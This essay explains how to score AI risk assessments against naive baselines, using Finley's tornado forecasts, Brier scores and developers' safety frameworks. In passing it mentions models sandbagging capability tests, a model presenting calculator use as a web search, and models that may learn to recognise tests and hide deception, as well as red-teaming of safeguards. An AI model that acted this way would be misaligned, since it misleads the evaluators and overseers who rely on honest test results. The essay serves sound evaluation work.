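# Scoring AI risk assessments against naive baselines: verification methods, evidence, and when to abstain

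## What a risk assessment predicts, and why accuracy alone says little

A risk assessment of an AI system is a stated judgement about how likely or how severe some harm, behaviour or capability of that system is. Assessors express it in words ("low risk"), levels or numbers. AI developers write them before releasing a model, outside evaluators write their own, and security organisations forecast how many software flaws will come to light and which ones attackers will use. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess systemic risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that both laws leave the method largely undefined.

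Many of these judgements are forecasts, so anyone who keeps a record of them can compare them with what happened. Meteorologists have done this in earnest since the 1880s and call it forecast verification. Their central idea is that a forecaster deserves credit only for doing better than a simple rule that needs no expertise, such as always predicting the usual weather for the season. The same test suits forecasts about AI from developers and security bodies.

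### Three kinds of assessment

Some assessments predict how often a model will misbehave once the public uses it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. Researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, would occur at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher. The prediction was far off, but OpenAI can measure the error because it can repeat the same count on real traffic after release (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

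The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, predicts each year how many new software flaws will be added to the public catalogue of "common vulnerabilities and exposures", or CVEs. Its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). If FIRST has estimated its uncertainty correctly, intervals like this should contain the true count nine years in ten. The year's final count will show whether this one did, but a correct result would be weak evidence of skill because the upper end of the interval is almost four times the lower.

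It is harder to say what a rating of dangerous capability predicts. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds that trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or tighter security, when a model reaches them. A developer might have to judge, for example, whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues object that such phrases lack the numerical definitions needed for consistent enforcement. They add that the tests behind a rating show whether a capability exists, but not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. A developer who rates a model "below the threshold" may not have named any event that could later prove the rating wrong.

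### Finley's tornado forecasts

The share of correct predictions is the most obvious measure of these assessors, but a poor one for grading any of them, as became clear long ago in an argument about tornado forecasts.

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experimental forecasting programme. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives its history. Finley divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and studied the weather maps drawn each morning and afternoon. Twice a day he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next several hours. A "favourable" call counted as correct only if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district during that period. Over three months the record came to this:

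| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (28 + 2,680), or 96.6% of the time. He published the figures without comment in July 1884. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that they contained a "serious fallacy". Anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by predicting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a map.

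Gilbert's point follows from the error counts. The constant rule makes 51 errors, all missed tornadoes, while Finley made 95, of which 23 were missed tornadoes and 72 were false alarms. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so the constant rule scores higher even though it misses every tornado. The 2,680 quiet occasions, most of which were easy to call, raise both scores so much that the difference between them looks trivial. When an event is rare, high accuracy mostly reflects its rarity, and an assessor who knew nothing would score just as high.

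Finley had some skill at forecasting tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his alarms and 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a district he had flagged was about 33 times as likely to be hit as one he had not. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example by Australian weather researchers, shows from the same table that his hit rate was just over one half, though he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. A farmer with a cellar might well have accepted that many false alarms. Nichols, one of the writers who joined the argument, wrote in 1890 that a much smaller chance can justify a tornado warning than an ordinary forecast, because so much more is at stake.

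Gilbert asked how many tornadoes Finley would have caught by issuing his 100 alarms at random. Chance would have given him 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8, and he caught 28. Gilbert credited the surplus to "skill in inference", perhaps the first use of the word "skill" in this literature, and turned it into a ratio that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts. Finley got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the share of quiet occasions that Finley had flagged (2.6%) from the share of tornadoes he had flagged (54.9%), which gives 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle arrived at 0.142. All three corrected for chance and found that Finley had some skill, but they disagreed widely on how much. The German meteorologist Köppen later doubted that any single number could express the worth of a forecast. Murphy shares that doubt and recommends keeping the whole table.

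### Probabilities, and how to score them

Part of Finley's trouble was that he could only forecast "favourable" or "unfavourable", not "28%". A *probability forecast* states the chance of the event as a number between 0 and 1. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* explains for security teams, issues such forecasts daily. A flaw with a score of 0.05 has an estimated 5% chance that someone will observe attackers exploiting it in the next 30 days.

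A *case* is one forecast together with its recorded outcome. The *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. In Finley's table it is 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. A *baseline* is a simple forecast to compare with the assessor's. One example is Gilbert's forecast of "no tornado" every time, which is 98.2% accurate. Another is a forecast of a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time.

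In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier proposed scoring probability forecasts by their squared error. Murphy split that score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973): the uncertainty of the events themselves, reliability (how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and resolution (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones).

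The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

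Brier chose this form because he worried that scoring could distort forecasts. He observed that under a bad scoring system, it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. A *proper scoring rule* removes that temptation, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while stating 0% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated forecast affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p.

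Accuracy does not have this property. A forecaster who must answer yes or no will be right most often by saying "no" whenever the chance of the event is below one half. Finley's alarms came true 28% of the time, so he would have been more accurate if he had cancelled all of them.

The *skill score* compares a forecast with the baseline. It is one minus the forecast's score divided by the baseline's score, so 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast did as well as the baseline, and a negative number means it did worse. Brier's paper gives an example with ten forecasts, in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures are twice the 0.095 and 0.21 that the modern formula gives.) The forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.19 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.55.

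If we treat Finley's alarms as forecasts of 100% and everything else as forecasts of 0%, his Brier score is 95 ÷ 2,803, or 0.034. Stating the base rate of 1.8% every time would have earned a better score of 0.018, so his skill score is −0.90. If we instead read each alarm as "28%" and each of the other forecasts as "0.9%", his Brier score falls to 0.015 and his skill score rises to +0.14. (This matches Doolittle's 0.142 because his measure, the squared correlation between forecast and outcome, equals the skill score after this correction.) This calculation somewhat overstates Finley's skill, since the corrected percentages come from the same table they are scored on, and a working forecaster would have had to learn them from earlier seasons. Still, most of his failure came from claiming certainty he did not have. An AI developer whose warnings are mostly false alarms could likewise be giving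 real information with far too much confidence.

### When the event has never happened

Forecast verification methods are hard to apply to much of AI risk because there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. This limits the expectation in JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, that the methods will transfer easily to other fields.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to ask how to validate a model of AI risk, meaning here a structured estimate of how an AI system's capabilities might lead to harm. They concentrated on catastrophic risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from some forms of loss of control over AI systems. The standard check on such an estimate is to compare its predictions with what later occurred, as insurers compare flood models with flood records. That check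 is unavailable here because the catastrophes the models anticipate have not occurred, and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, where records are comparatively rich, sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and the usual vulnerability databases do not record whether AI played a part.

Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Finley's problem also applies here in an extreme form. Someone who has predicted "no AI catastrophe this year" every year so far has been 100% accurate, but that is no evidence that they understand the risk.

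The workshop participants did not resolve the difficulty, but they suggested some partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, which varies an uncertain input to see how far the final estimate moves. If the estimate barely moves, an error in that input matters less. Another is to check whether the model ranks its inputs in the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests does not guarantee an accurate picture of real risk. For example, a rule that always answers "no tornado" is completely stable but misses every tornado.

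Their other suggestion, to test parts of the risk model, is more promising. Researchers already run "uplift studies", which measure, for instance, how much better novice hackers do at a set challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI model. If a risk model includes an estimate of that improvement, the estimate is a prediction researchers can test, even if the cyberattack at the end of the risk model's chain of events never happens.

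Much of what assessors predict is less severe and can be checked against outcomes. The rate of calculator hacking was predicted and later observed, new entries join the CVE catalogue every day, and each exploitation forecast can be scored after 30 days. Rarer harms are harder to measure. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Most forecasts of catastrophe will therefore have to go unscored, and the practical question is how much of an assessor's other work can be scored.

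## Writing an assessment so that it can be scored

How much of an assessor's work anyone can score depends largely on how the assessor words it. To make a sentence such as "This model poses a high cyber risk" scorable, the assessor has to settle six things in advance:

1. The event, described so that an outsider could check whether it happened.
2. The population of cases: the models, users or conversations that the forecast covers, and the similar forecasts that belong in the same record.
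3. The time window, with a start and an end.
4. The conditions: whether the developer has released the model, which safeguards are on, and who has access with what tools.
5. The probability.
6. The *outcome rule*, which is the written rule, fixed in advance, for what will count as the event having happened. It names the evidence and the judge, and covers the possibility that the evidence never arrives.

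An assessor who leaves any of these undefined can define it after seeing the outcome, in whatever way makes the forecast look right.

### Rewriting a real rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

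The announcement was a useful warning, but nobody could have scored it, because "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5% or 90%, and OpenAI set no date by which it would know. Here is one way to turn the part about unknown flaws into a forecast, with illustrative numbers because OpenAI gave none.

> There is a 60% chance that, between 7 August and 5 November 2026, Astra will build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in at least 5 of the 20 systems on a list published today, including at least one flaw of critical severity. The UK AI Security Institute will run the test, using ordinary security tools, up to $50,000 of computing per system and a version of Astra that does not refuse requests. Nobody may help the model after the first instruction. An exploit counts if it works three times in a row on a fully updated copy of the system and the vendor confirms it did not know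 of the flaw. If the Institute has not completed the test by 5 November, the forecast is void.

The new version replaces "many" with 5 out of 20. Another assessor might prefer 10, with a lower probability, but either number gives a forecast that can be proved wrong. Publishing the list stops anyone from picking easy targets afterwards. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would include trivial flaws, which are not a concern, so the new version requires only one flaw rated critical on the industry's standard severity scale. It also replaces "hardened" with "fully updated", which is a weaker condition but easy to check.

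The budget matters because a model that fails with $1,000 of computing may succeed with $50,000. Testing a version that does not refuse measures what Astra can do. A forecast about what customers could do with Astra would require testing the released version with its safeguards. The population should be every new model that OpenAI assesses for Critical cyber capability, with the same claim made about each, because one result is very weak evidence about the assessor.

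The rewrite leaves out novel attacks, which need a different test and their own forecast. If novel attacks had a 30% chance, the chance that Astra is Critical on either ground would be between 60% (if novel attacks occurred only with the exploits) and 90% (if the two never occurred together).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September, 25 days after the warning, that the model met the Critical threshold. If the outcome rule had been "OpenAI rates Astra Critical", the forecast would have come true. That rule is easy to apply, but it makes OpenAI the judge of its own forecast. The announcement's wording was also looser than the definition's. The definition requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement describes no person "guiding each step". This may just be a plain-language paraphrase, but a model that needed one hint a day would fit the September wording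 without meeting the definition.

### Turning words and levels into probabilities

Many assessors state likelihoods in words. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Supporting claims use "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

Terms such as "very unlikely" have no common meaning. Under a 2015 directive, US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for chances of 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 0% to 10%. An assessor can remove the ambiguity by giving a number beside the word. If only a range is available, a scorer can calculate the score at both ends. On the intelligence scale, "very unlikely" gets a Brier score between 0.0025 and 0.04 if the event does not happen, and between 0.64 and 0.90 if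 it does. Without a number or a scale, the scorer has to look up how often the event followed the word in the past. For Finley's "favourable", that was 28% of the time. This method requires many cases, all earlier than the ones being tested.

Numbers also let readers see how an assessor has combined the evidence. Suppose a developer starts from a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and has two lines of evidence that would each cut the odds by a factor of four on its own. If the two lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If both rest on the same observation, the odds fall only to 1 to 16, or about 6%, though an assessor could describe either result as "very unlikely".

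A level such as "High" describes how capable a model is, but not how sure the assessor is. The assessor can express that by giving a probability of reaching each threshold, for example 80% that the model is at least High and 25% that it is Critical. Levels of harm also need a principled basis, because without one a step from 2 to 3 may represent far less harm than a step from 3 to 4, and an average level means little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found only 36 that distinguished degrees of severity, of which 14 gave a principled reason for the distinctions.

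A failure rate on a test describes only the prompts in that test, so it is not a forecast. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an "observed frequency" for this reason. To get closer to a forecast, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are among real users. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. After the adjustment, the estimates are about 1.1 and 6.9 answered requests per 100,000, so the difference grows from twofold to sixfold. The calculation assumes that the model refuses harmful requests from real users as often as it refuses those in the test.

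### What current frameworks ask for

Developers' safety frameworks contain parts of this procedure. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to deciding in advance which test results would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, which is a good start on an outcome rule. But an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and OpenAI does not commit to stating a probability or a date. Some of the framework's thresholds are still close to scorable. For example, one sign of Critical self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

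OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. In it, the company says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, including harm from cyberattacks and from loss of control. It counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people would therefore count under the legal definition but not under the older one, so a forecast of "severe harm" has to state which definition it uses.

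Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a more exact threshold, which covers AI that speeds up AI research. It requires, in part, that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, defined as two years of baseline progress in one year. If the baseline is a ninefold improvement a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The word "expect" makes the threshold hard to score, because Anthropic could declare it met based on its own forecast. A scorable version would keep "observe" for the outcome and attach a probability and a date to "expect".

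Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months. It will review earlier reports for changes in safeguards and for missed goals, but the listed topics do not include whether earlier risk estimates were accurate. The yearly outside review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic comes closer to a scorable forecast when it sets goals for itself. In February 2026 it stated "moderate confidence" that by 1 January 2027 it would have an internal method for getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The forecast had an event, a deadline and a planned comparison, but no number for "moderate" and no outside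 judge. The comparison Anthropic describes is with bug bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. A rule set in February for judging the outcome would have settled whether the comparison also had to cover chemical weapons.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "alert thresholds", which are test results meant to signal that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. Each alert is in effect a forecast with a time window but no probability.

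Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the July 2025 text, signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a time range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A distribution is much easier to score. "Between 2027 and 2029" includes no probability, whereas "20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028" gives two probabilities to check, although a single arrival date settles both. The tables of risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, contain no dates.

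### Judging a capability that nobody can observe directly

The outcome used to score a capability assessment has to come from later and stronger testing, a panel of experts, or what people do with the model, because capability can't be measured directly the way rainfall can.

Tests tend to miss capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may reveal more. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A positive result is therefore fairly firm, but later tests may overturn a negative one. Without a closing date, a forecast that a model has some capability could stay open indefinitely after negative results.

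Choosing which models to test thoroughly adds another bias. If a model's automated test results stay below the preset levels, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. Wrongly low ratings are then the least likely to be discovered, which makes the assessor's record look better than it is. A developer could correct for this by running the full tests on a random sample of the models it has cleared.

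Experts on a panel can weigh evidence that no single test captures. But they may share the assessor's assumptions, and they may lean towards the original rating if they have seen it, so it would help to withhold the rating until they have voted. They also need test results, since experts struggle to give informed judgements without data, as Jackson and colleagues observe.

Real-world use can be the most convincing evidence, and confirmed misuse can prove that a rating was too low. But this evidence is badly incomplete, because attackers hide their methods and investigators often cannot tell how much an AI system contributed. A year without known attacks cannot prove that a rating was too high, since it might mean that the model is incapable, that its safeguards worked or that nobody tried.

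For most capability forecasts, the best outcome rule is a test chosen in advance and scored by an outside judge. Forecasters can add that a confirmed real-world case within the forecast window overrides a failed test.

### Cancelled releases and successful warnings

Many forecasts about an AI model assume that its developer will release it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A forecast of what users will do in the 90 days after a release has no outcome to score if the model is never released.

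The assessor can avoid confusion by issuing two forecasts, for example a 70% chance of release by June and, if that happens, a 10% chance of a serious incident within 90 days. The release forecast is always scored, but the incident forecast is void without a release, and the assessor should report how many forecasts were voided. The assessor could instead multiply the two into a 7% chance of "a release and an incident", which anyone can settle, but a forecaster who predicted few incidents would then get credit whenever a release was cancelled. However, voiding means that the scored forecasts will mostly concern safer models, because developers are more likely to hold back the ones that worry them.

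Pauses in training cause similar problems for forecasts of dates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one stage of training on its latest models, while its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. A forecast of when OpenAI would reach the next capability level might have been wrong because of a security decision, even if the forecaster had judged the technology correctly. The forecast's conditions should state whether time spent in such pauses counts toward the deadline.

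A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. After its August warning about Astra, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. If no attack follows, the danger may have been small or the safeguards may have worked. A *conditional forecast* separates these possibilities by giving one probability of harm without the new safeguards and another with them. Only one of these conditions will occur, so only one probability can be scored.

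Scoring only the forecast whose condition occurs can be misleading. For example, 20 of 100 models might each have a 50% chance of causing some harm without extra safeguards, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart would correctly give each model the average, 14%. If the developer can tell them apart and adds safeguards to the 20 dangerous ones, about 5% of the unprotected models will cause harm, and the forecast will seem almost three times too high. The comparison is fair only if the forecast already accounts for whatever led the developer to add safeguards.

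Assessors may also have an incentive to exaggerate. An assessor who wants the safeguards can claim a 90% chance of harm without them. If this persuades the developer to add them, that forecast becomes void, so the exaggeration doesn't hurt the assessor's score, even under a proper scoring rule. For minor harms, the developer could deal with both problems by applying a new safeguard to a randomly chosen share of users. The two groups would then be alike at the start, and the assessor would get a score for both probabilities. This works only if the groups do not affect each other, which would not be the case if, say, blocked users could switch to unprotected accounts. For catastrophic harms, no responsible developer would withhold a safeguard at random, so the forecast of harm without it has to go unscored.

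### Scoring the steps before a harm

Part of a forecast of catastrophe may still be scorable. Jackson and colleagues describe one method that breaks a harm down into how often people attempt it, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose an assessor expects 20 attempts at some cyberattack each year and believes that AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. The assessor is then predicting that successful attacks will rise from one a year to two. An uplift study can test whether the success rate doubles. Applying its result to real attacks requires assuming that the participants resemble attackers and that the study's task resembles a real attack.

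An assessor can estimate the probability of each step correctly and still get the total wrong by misjudging how the steps are related. If an attack has two stages and each succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time when the stages are independent, but up to 10% of the time when the same skill decides both. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Ten uncertain quantities form 45 pairs, any of which might be linked.

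Near misses, such as an intrusion that a monitor stops in time, are more common than disasters, so forecasts of them build up a track record sooner. Using near misses as evidence about disasters assumes that a steady share of them would otherwise have ended badly, and that observers notice a steady share of them. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and testing that it had not previously covered. This made its later alert counts hard to compare with earlier ones, because a rise could come from more problems or just from more monitoring. Such a change would affect a forecast of alerts per monitored session less than a forecast of total alerts, provided the detectors and the mix of work stayed the same.

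Assessors can also forecast precursor behaviours, such as how often a model will deceive its testers or try to gain unauthorised access. This assumes that the behaviour and the eventual harm share a cause, and that training does not break the link between them. If a developer trains a model until it stops deceiving testers, a forecast of little deception in tests will come true, but the model may only have learned to recognise tests.

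### Assessments that nobody can score

An assessment cannot be scored if two people who disagree about AI risk could both read the full record on the closing date and still reasonably claim to have been right.

Many assessments are unscorable only because their wording omits a date, an event or a judge. They should be labelled "not scorable as written" until the assessor supplies what is missing. Others cannot be scored however carefully they are worded, because the outcome would come too late or too rarely, or because they concern a course of action that nobody took. These should be labelled "unscored judgement", with the reason and a list of any steps that can be tested. For example, an estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic might be labelled "unscored judgement: no outcomes expected; uplift estimate due for testing in March". An assessor's accuracy figures should exclude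 both kinds, because otherwise every year without an event would count as a success.

Anthropic claims that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. Discovering such misalignment would count heavily against the claim, but finding none could never confirm it, because well-hidden misalignment would also be likely to go unfound. Anthropic could add a forecast that a named outside team, with stated access and six months to search, will find none. That forecast could be scored, though the original claim would remain an unscored judgement.

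## Choosing the baseline

A Brier score of 0.1 can be good or bad, depending on how often the event happens, as Mason (2008) explains in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*. If the event happens half the time, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25, so a Brier score of 0.1 gives a skill score of +0.60. If it happens one time in ten, always forecasting 10% scores 0.09, and the skill score falls to −0.11. Using a baseline other than the base rate can also change the sign.

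### Six candidates

| Baseline | Forecast | Data needed | Hard to beat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | k ÷ n, if the event happened in k of n comparable cases | Past cases with outcomes | The cases are alike and the rate is stable |
| Persistence | The last value, x | One recent measurement | Conditions change slowly and the forecast is for the near future |
| Trend | x + hb, where b is the recent change per period and h the number of periods ahead | Several measurements on the same scale | Growth is steady |
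| Constant "safe" or "alarm" | 0% or 100% every time | None | The event is very rare or nearly certain, or one kind of error costs far more than the other |
| Crowd or market | The median forecast or the market price | A live question with the same outcome rule | Many informed people are forecasting |
| Existing cheap tool | The tool's output | The tool's output on the day of issue | The tool already uses the obvious evidence |

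Suppose outside testers broke the safeguards of 30 of the last 40 comparable AI models within a week of release. The *base rate* forecast for the next model is then 75%. If they had broken none, the same calculation would give 0%, which is too confident after only 40 cases. A common correction, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where k is the number of models broken and n is the total, gives about 2%.

*Persistence* suits quantities such as how often a model misleads its users. The developer should carry over the previous model's rate rather than its raw count, because the number of conversations can change. If a model produced 300 bad replies in 10 million conversations and the developer expects 15 million next month, the baseline should be 450 bad replies. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar adjustment called "smart persistence". Yesterday's solar output is a poor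 guide if the days are getting longer, so forecasters carry over the ratio of actual output to what a cloudless sky would have given.

A mixture of persistence and the long-run average is often more accurate than either alone. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a stable average and each value has a correlation of r with the next. Always forecasting the average gives a mean squared error equal to the quantity's variance. Persistence gives an error of 2(1 − r) times the variance. The best mixture, which puts weight r on the last value and 1 − r on the average, gives 1 − r² times the variance. If r is 0.5 and the variance is 1, both simple rules have an error of 1 and the mixture has an error of 0.75. A forecaster with an error of 0.8 would then have a skill score of +0.20 against either simple rule but −0.07 against the mixture. Murphy (1992) complained in *Climatology, persistence, and their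 linear combination as standards of reference* that meteorologists had known about the mixture for some 30 years and hardly ever used it.

A *trend* baseline extends recent growth, using multiplication when the growth is a steady percentage. If AI models can complete four-hour software tasks and that length doubles every six months, the baseline for a year from now is 16 hours. A forecaster can use the rule's past errors to convert this forecast into a probability. If the true figure was at least 25% above the rule's forecast in 3 of 20 earlier attempts, the chance of reaching 20 hours, which is 25% above 16, is about 15%.

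Without a trend baseline, forecasters can get credit for noticing that things are changing. Barnston et al. (2010) found that seasonal forecasts were generally more skilful for temperature than for rainfall, partly because forecasters had correctly raised the odds of warm seasons as the climate warmed. El Niño researchers have a stricter comparison, a "no skill" control forecast that combines persistence, trend and base rate (Lloyd-Hughes et al., 2004).

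If an event happens with frequency p, a constant forecast of 0% has a Brier score of p, always slightly worse than the p(1 − p) from forecasting the base rate. The choice of baseline matters more for yes-or-no decisions. Briggs and Ruppert show in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that the best naive prediction depends on both the base rate and the loss from errors. Suppose 5% of the suspicious sessions on an AI service are attacks, an unnecessary review causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed attack causes a loss of 50. Per 100 sessions, the total loss is 250 units if nothing is reviewed and 95 if everything is. A classifier that picks sessions for review therefore has to beat reviewing everything, even though labelling every session safe is 95% accurate.

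Market prices are a hard baseline to beat. ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting, draws some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with that price. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had reported that AI models "have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench". Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their median did not clearly beat the price either, so the two findings are compatible.

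A market baseline also exposes copying. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that an AI system may match human forecasts because it has read them. A system that always copied the market price would show considerable skill when scored against a base rate, but none when scored against the price.

The last candidate is a *cheap tool* that already exists. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System is the obvious choice for forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a ranking of AI models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as its baseline by setting that model's skill at zero. Baselines like this need regular replacement. The same overview reports that the median public forecaster fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about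 a year, so beating the public was a much weaker result in October 2025 than in 2024.

### Why 50% is almost never fair

A forecast of 50% is a strong and usually wrong claim about how often things happen, even when it is meant as a neutral expression of ignorance. If a harm occurs in 5% of cases, always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always forecasting 5% gives 0.0475. Someone who knows only the base rate would therefore have a skill score of +0.81 against a 50% baseline.

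Assigning 50% is also an inconsistent way to express ignorance. If three companies are competing to release the first model with some capability, a person who knows nothing about them can't give each a 50% chance of winning, because the chances would add up to 150%.

ForecastBench reports results on a scale from 0% to 100%, where 50% matches always guessing coin-flip odds, as Good Judgment explains in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. This midpoint makes the scale easier to read, but a score above it is not evidence of skill.

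A 50% baseline is fair if the event happens about half the time, for example when the question is whether a value will exceed its usual median. It is also the right baseline for a test that Mason and Weigel propose in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*. The scorer takes one case where the event happened and one where it did not, and tries to tell from the forecasts which is which. Guessing succeeds half the time, however rare the event. Finley's tornado forecasts succeeded 76% of the time on this test.

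### A working rule

The scorer should compare an assessor with the strongest simple forecast available on the day the assessment was issued. The scorer should fix that baseline before anyone knows the outcomes, and also report the assessor's skill against several other baselines.

"Strongest" here means the candidate with the best record on earlier cases. Murphy reports that meteorologists generally agree the most accurate naive method should be the standard. But if the scorer picks the winner after the outcomes are in, the assessor has to beat whichever of six rules was luckiest. Letting the assessor choose is worse. Mason (2007), in *Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?*, included this in a mock guide to overselling forecasts, which advises forecasters to choose the baseline that makes them look best and their opponents worst.

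Suppose an assessor forecasts whether each of 100 new models will set a record on some benchmark. Eighty do, and the assessor's Brier score is 0.15. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, always saying "yes" scores 0.20, the 70% base rate from earlier releases scores 0.17, and a trend rule scores 0.14. The assessor's skill against these four baselines is +0.40, +0.25, +0.12 and −0.07. If the trend rule also had the best record on earlier releases, it is the main baseline, and the assessor did worse than it. If the base rate had the better record, the assessor's main result is +0.12, even though the trend rule did better in the end, because nobody had good reason to prefer the trend rule when the forecasts were made.

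It is less obvious what should count as a low-effort baseline. In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015) found that the measured skill of flood forecasts varied with the baseline. An earlier abstract of the study reports that the best baseline for Europe's flood warning system was to run the river model on the latest observed weather. A river model is more complex than a naive rule, but the forecasters already had one, and this comparison shows how much the weather forecast adds. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether expert review improves on automated test results should use a simple formula applied to those results as the baseline.

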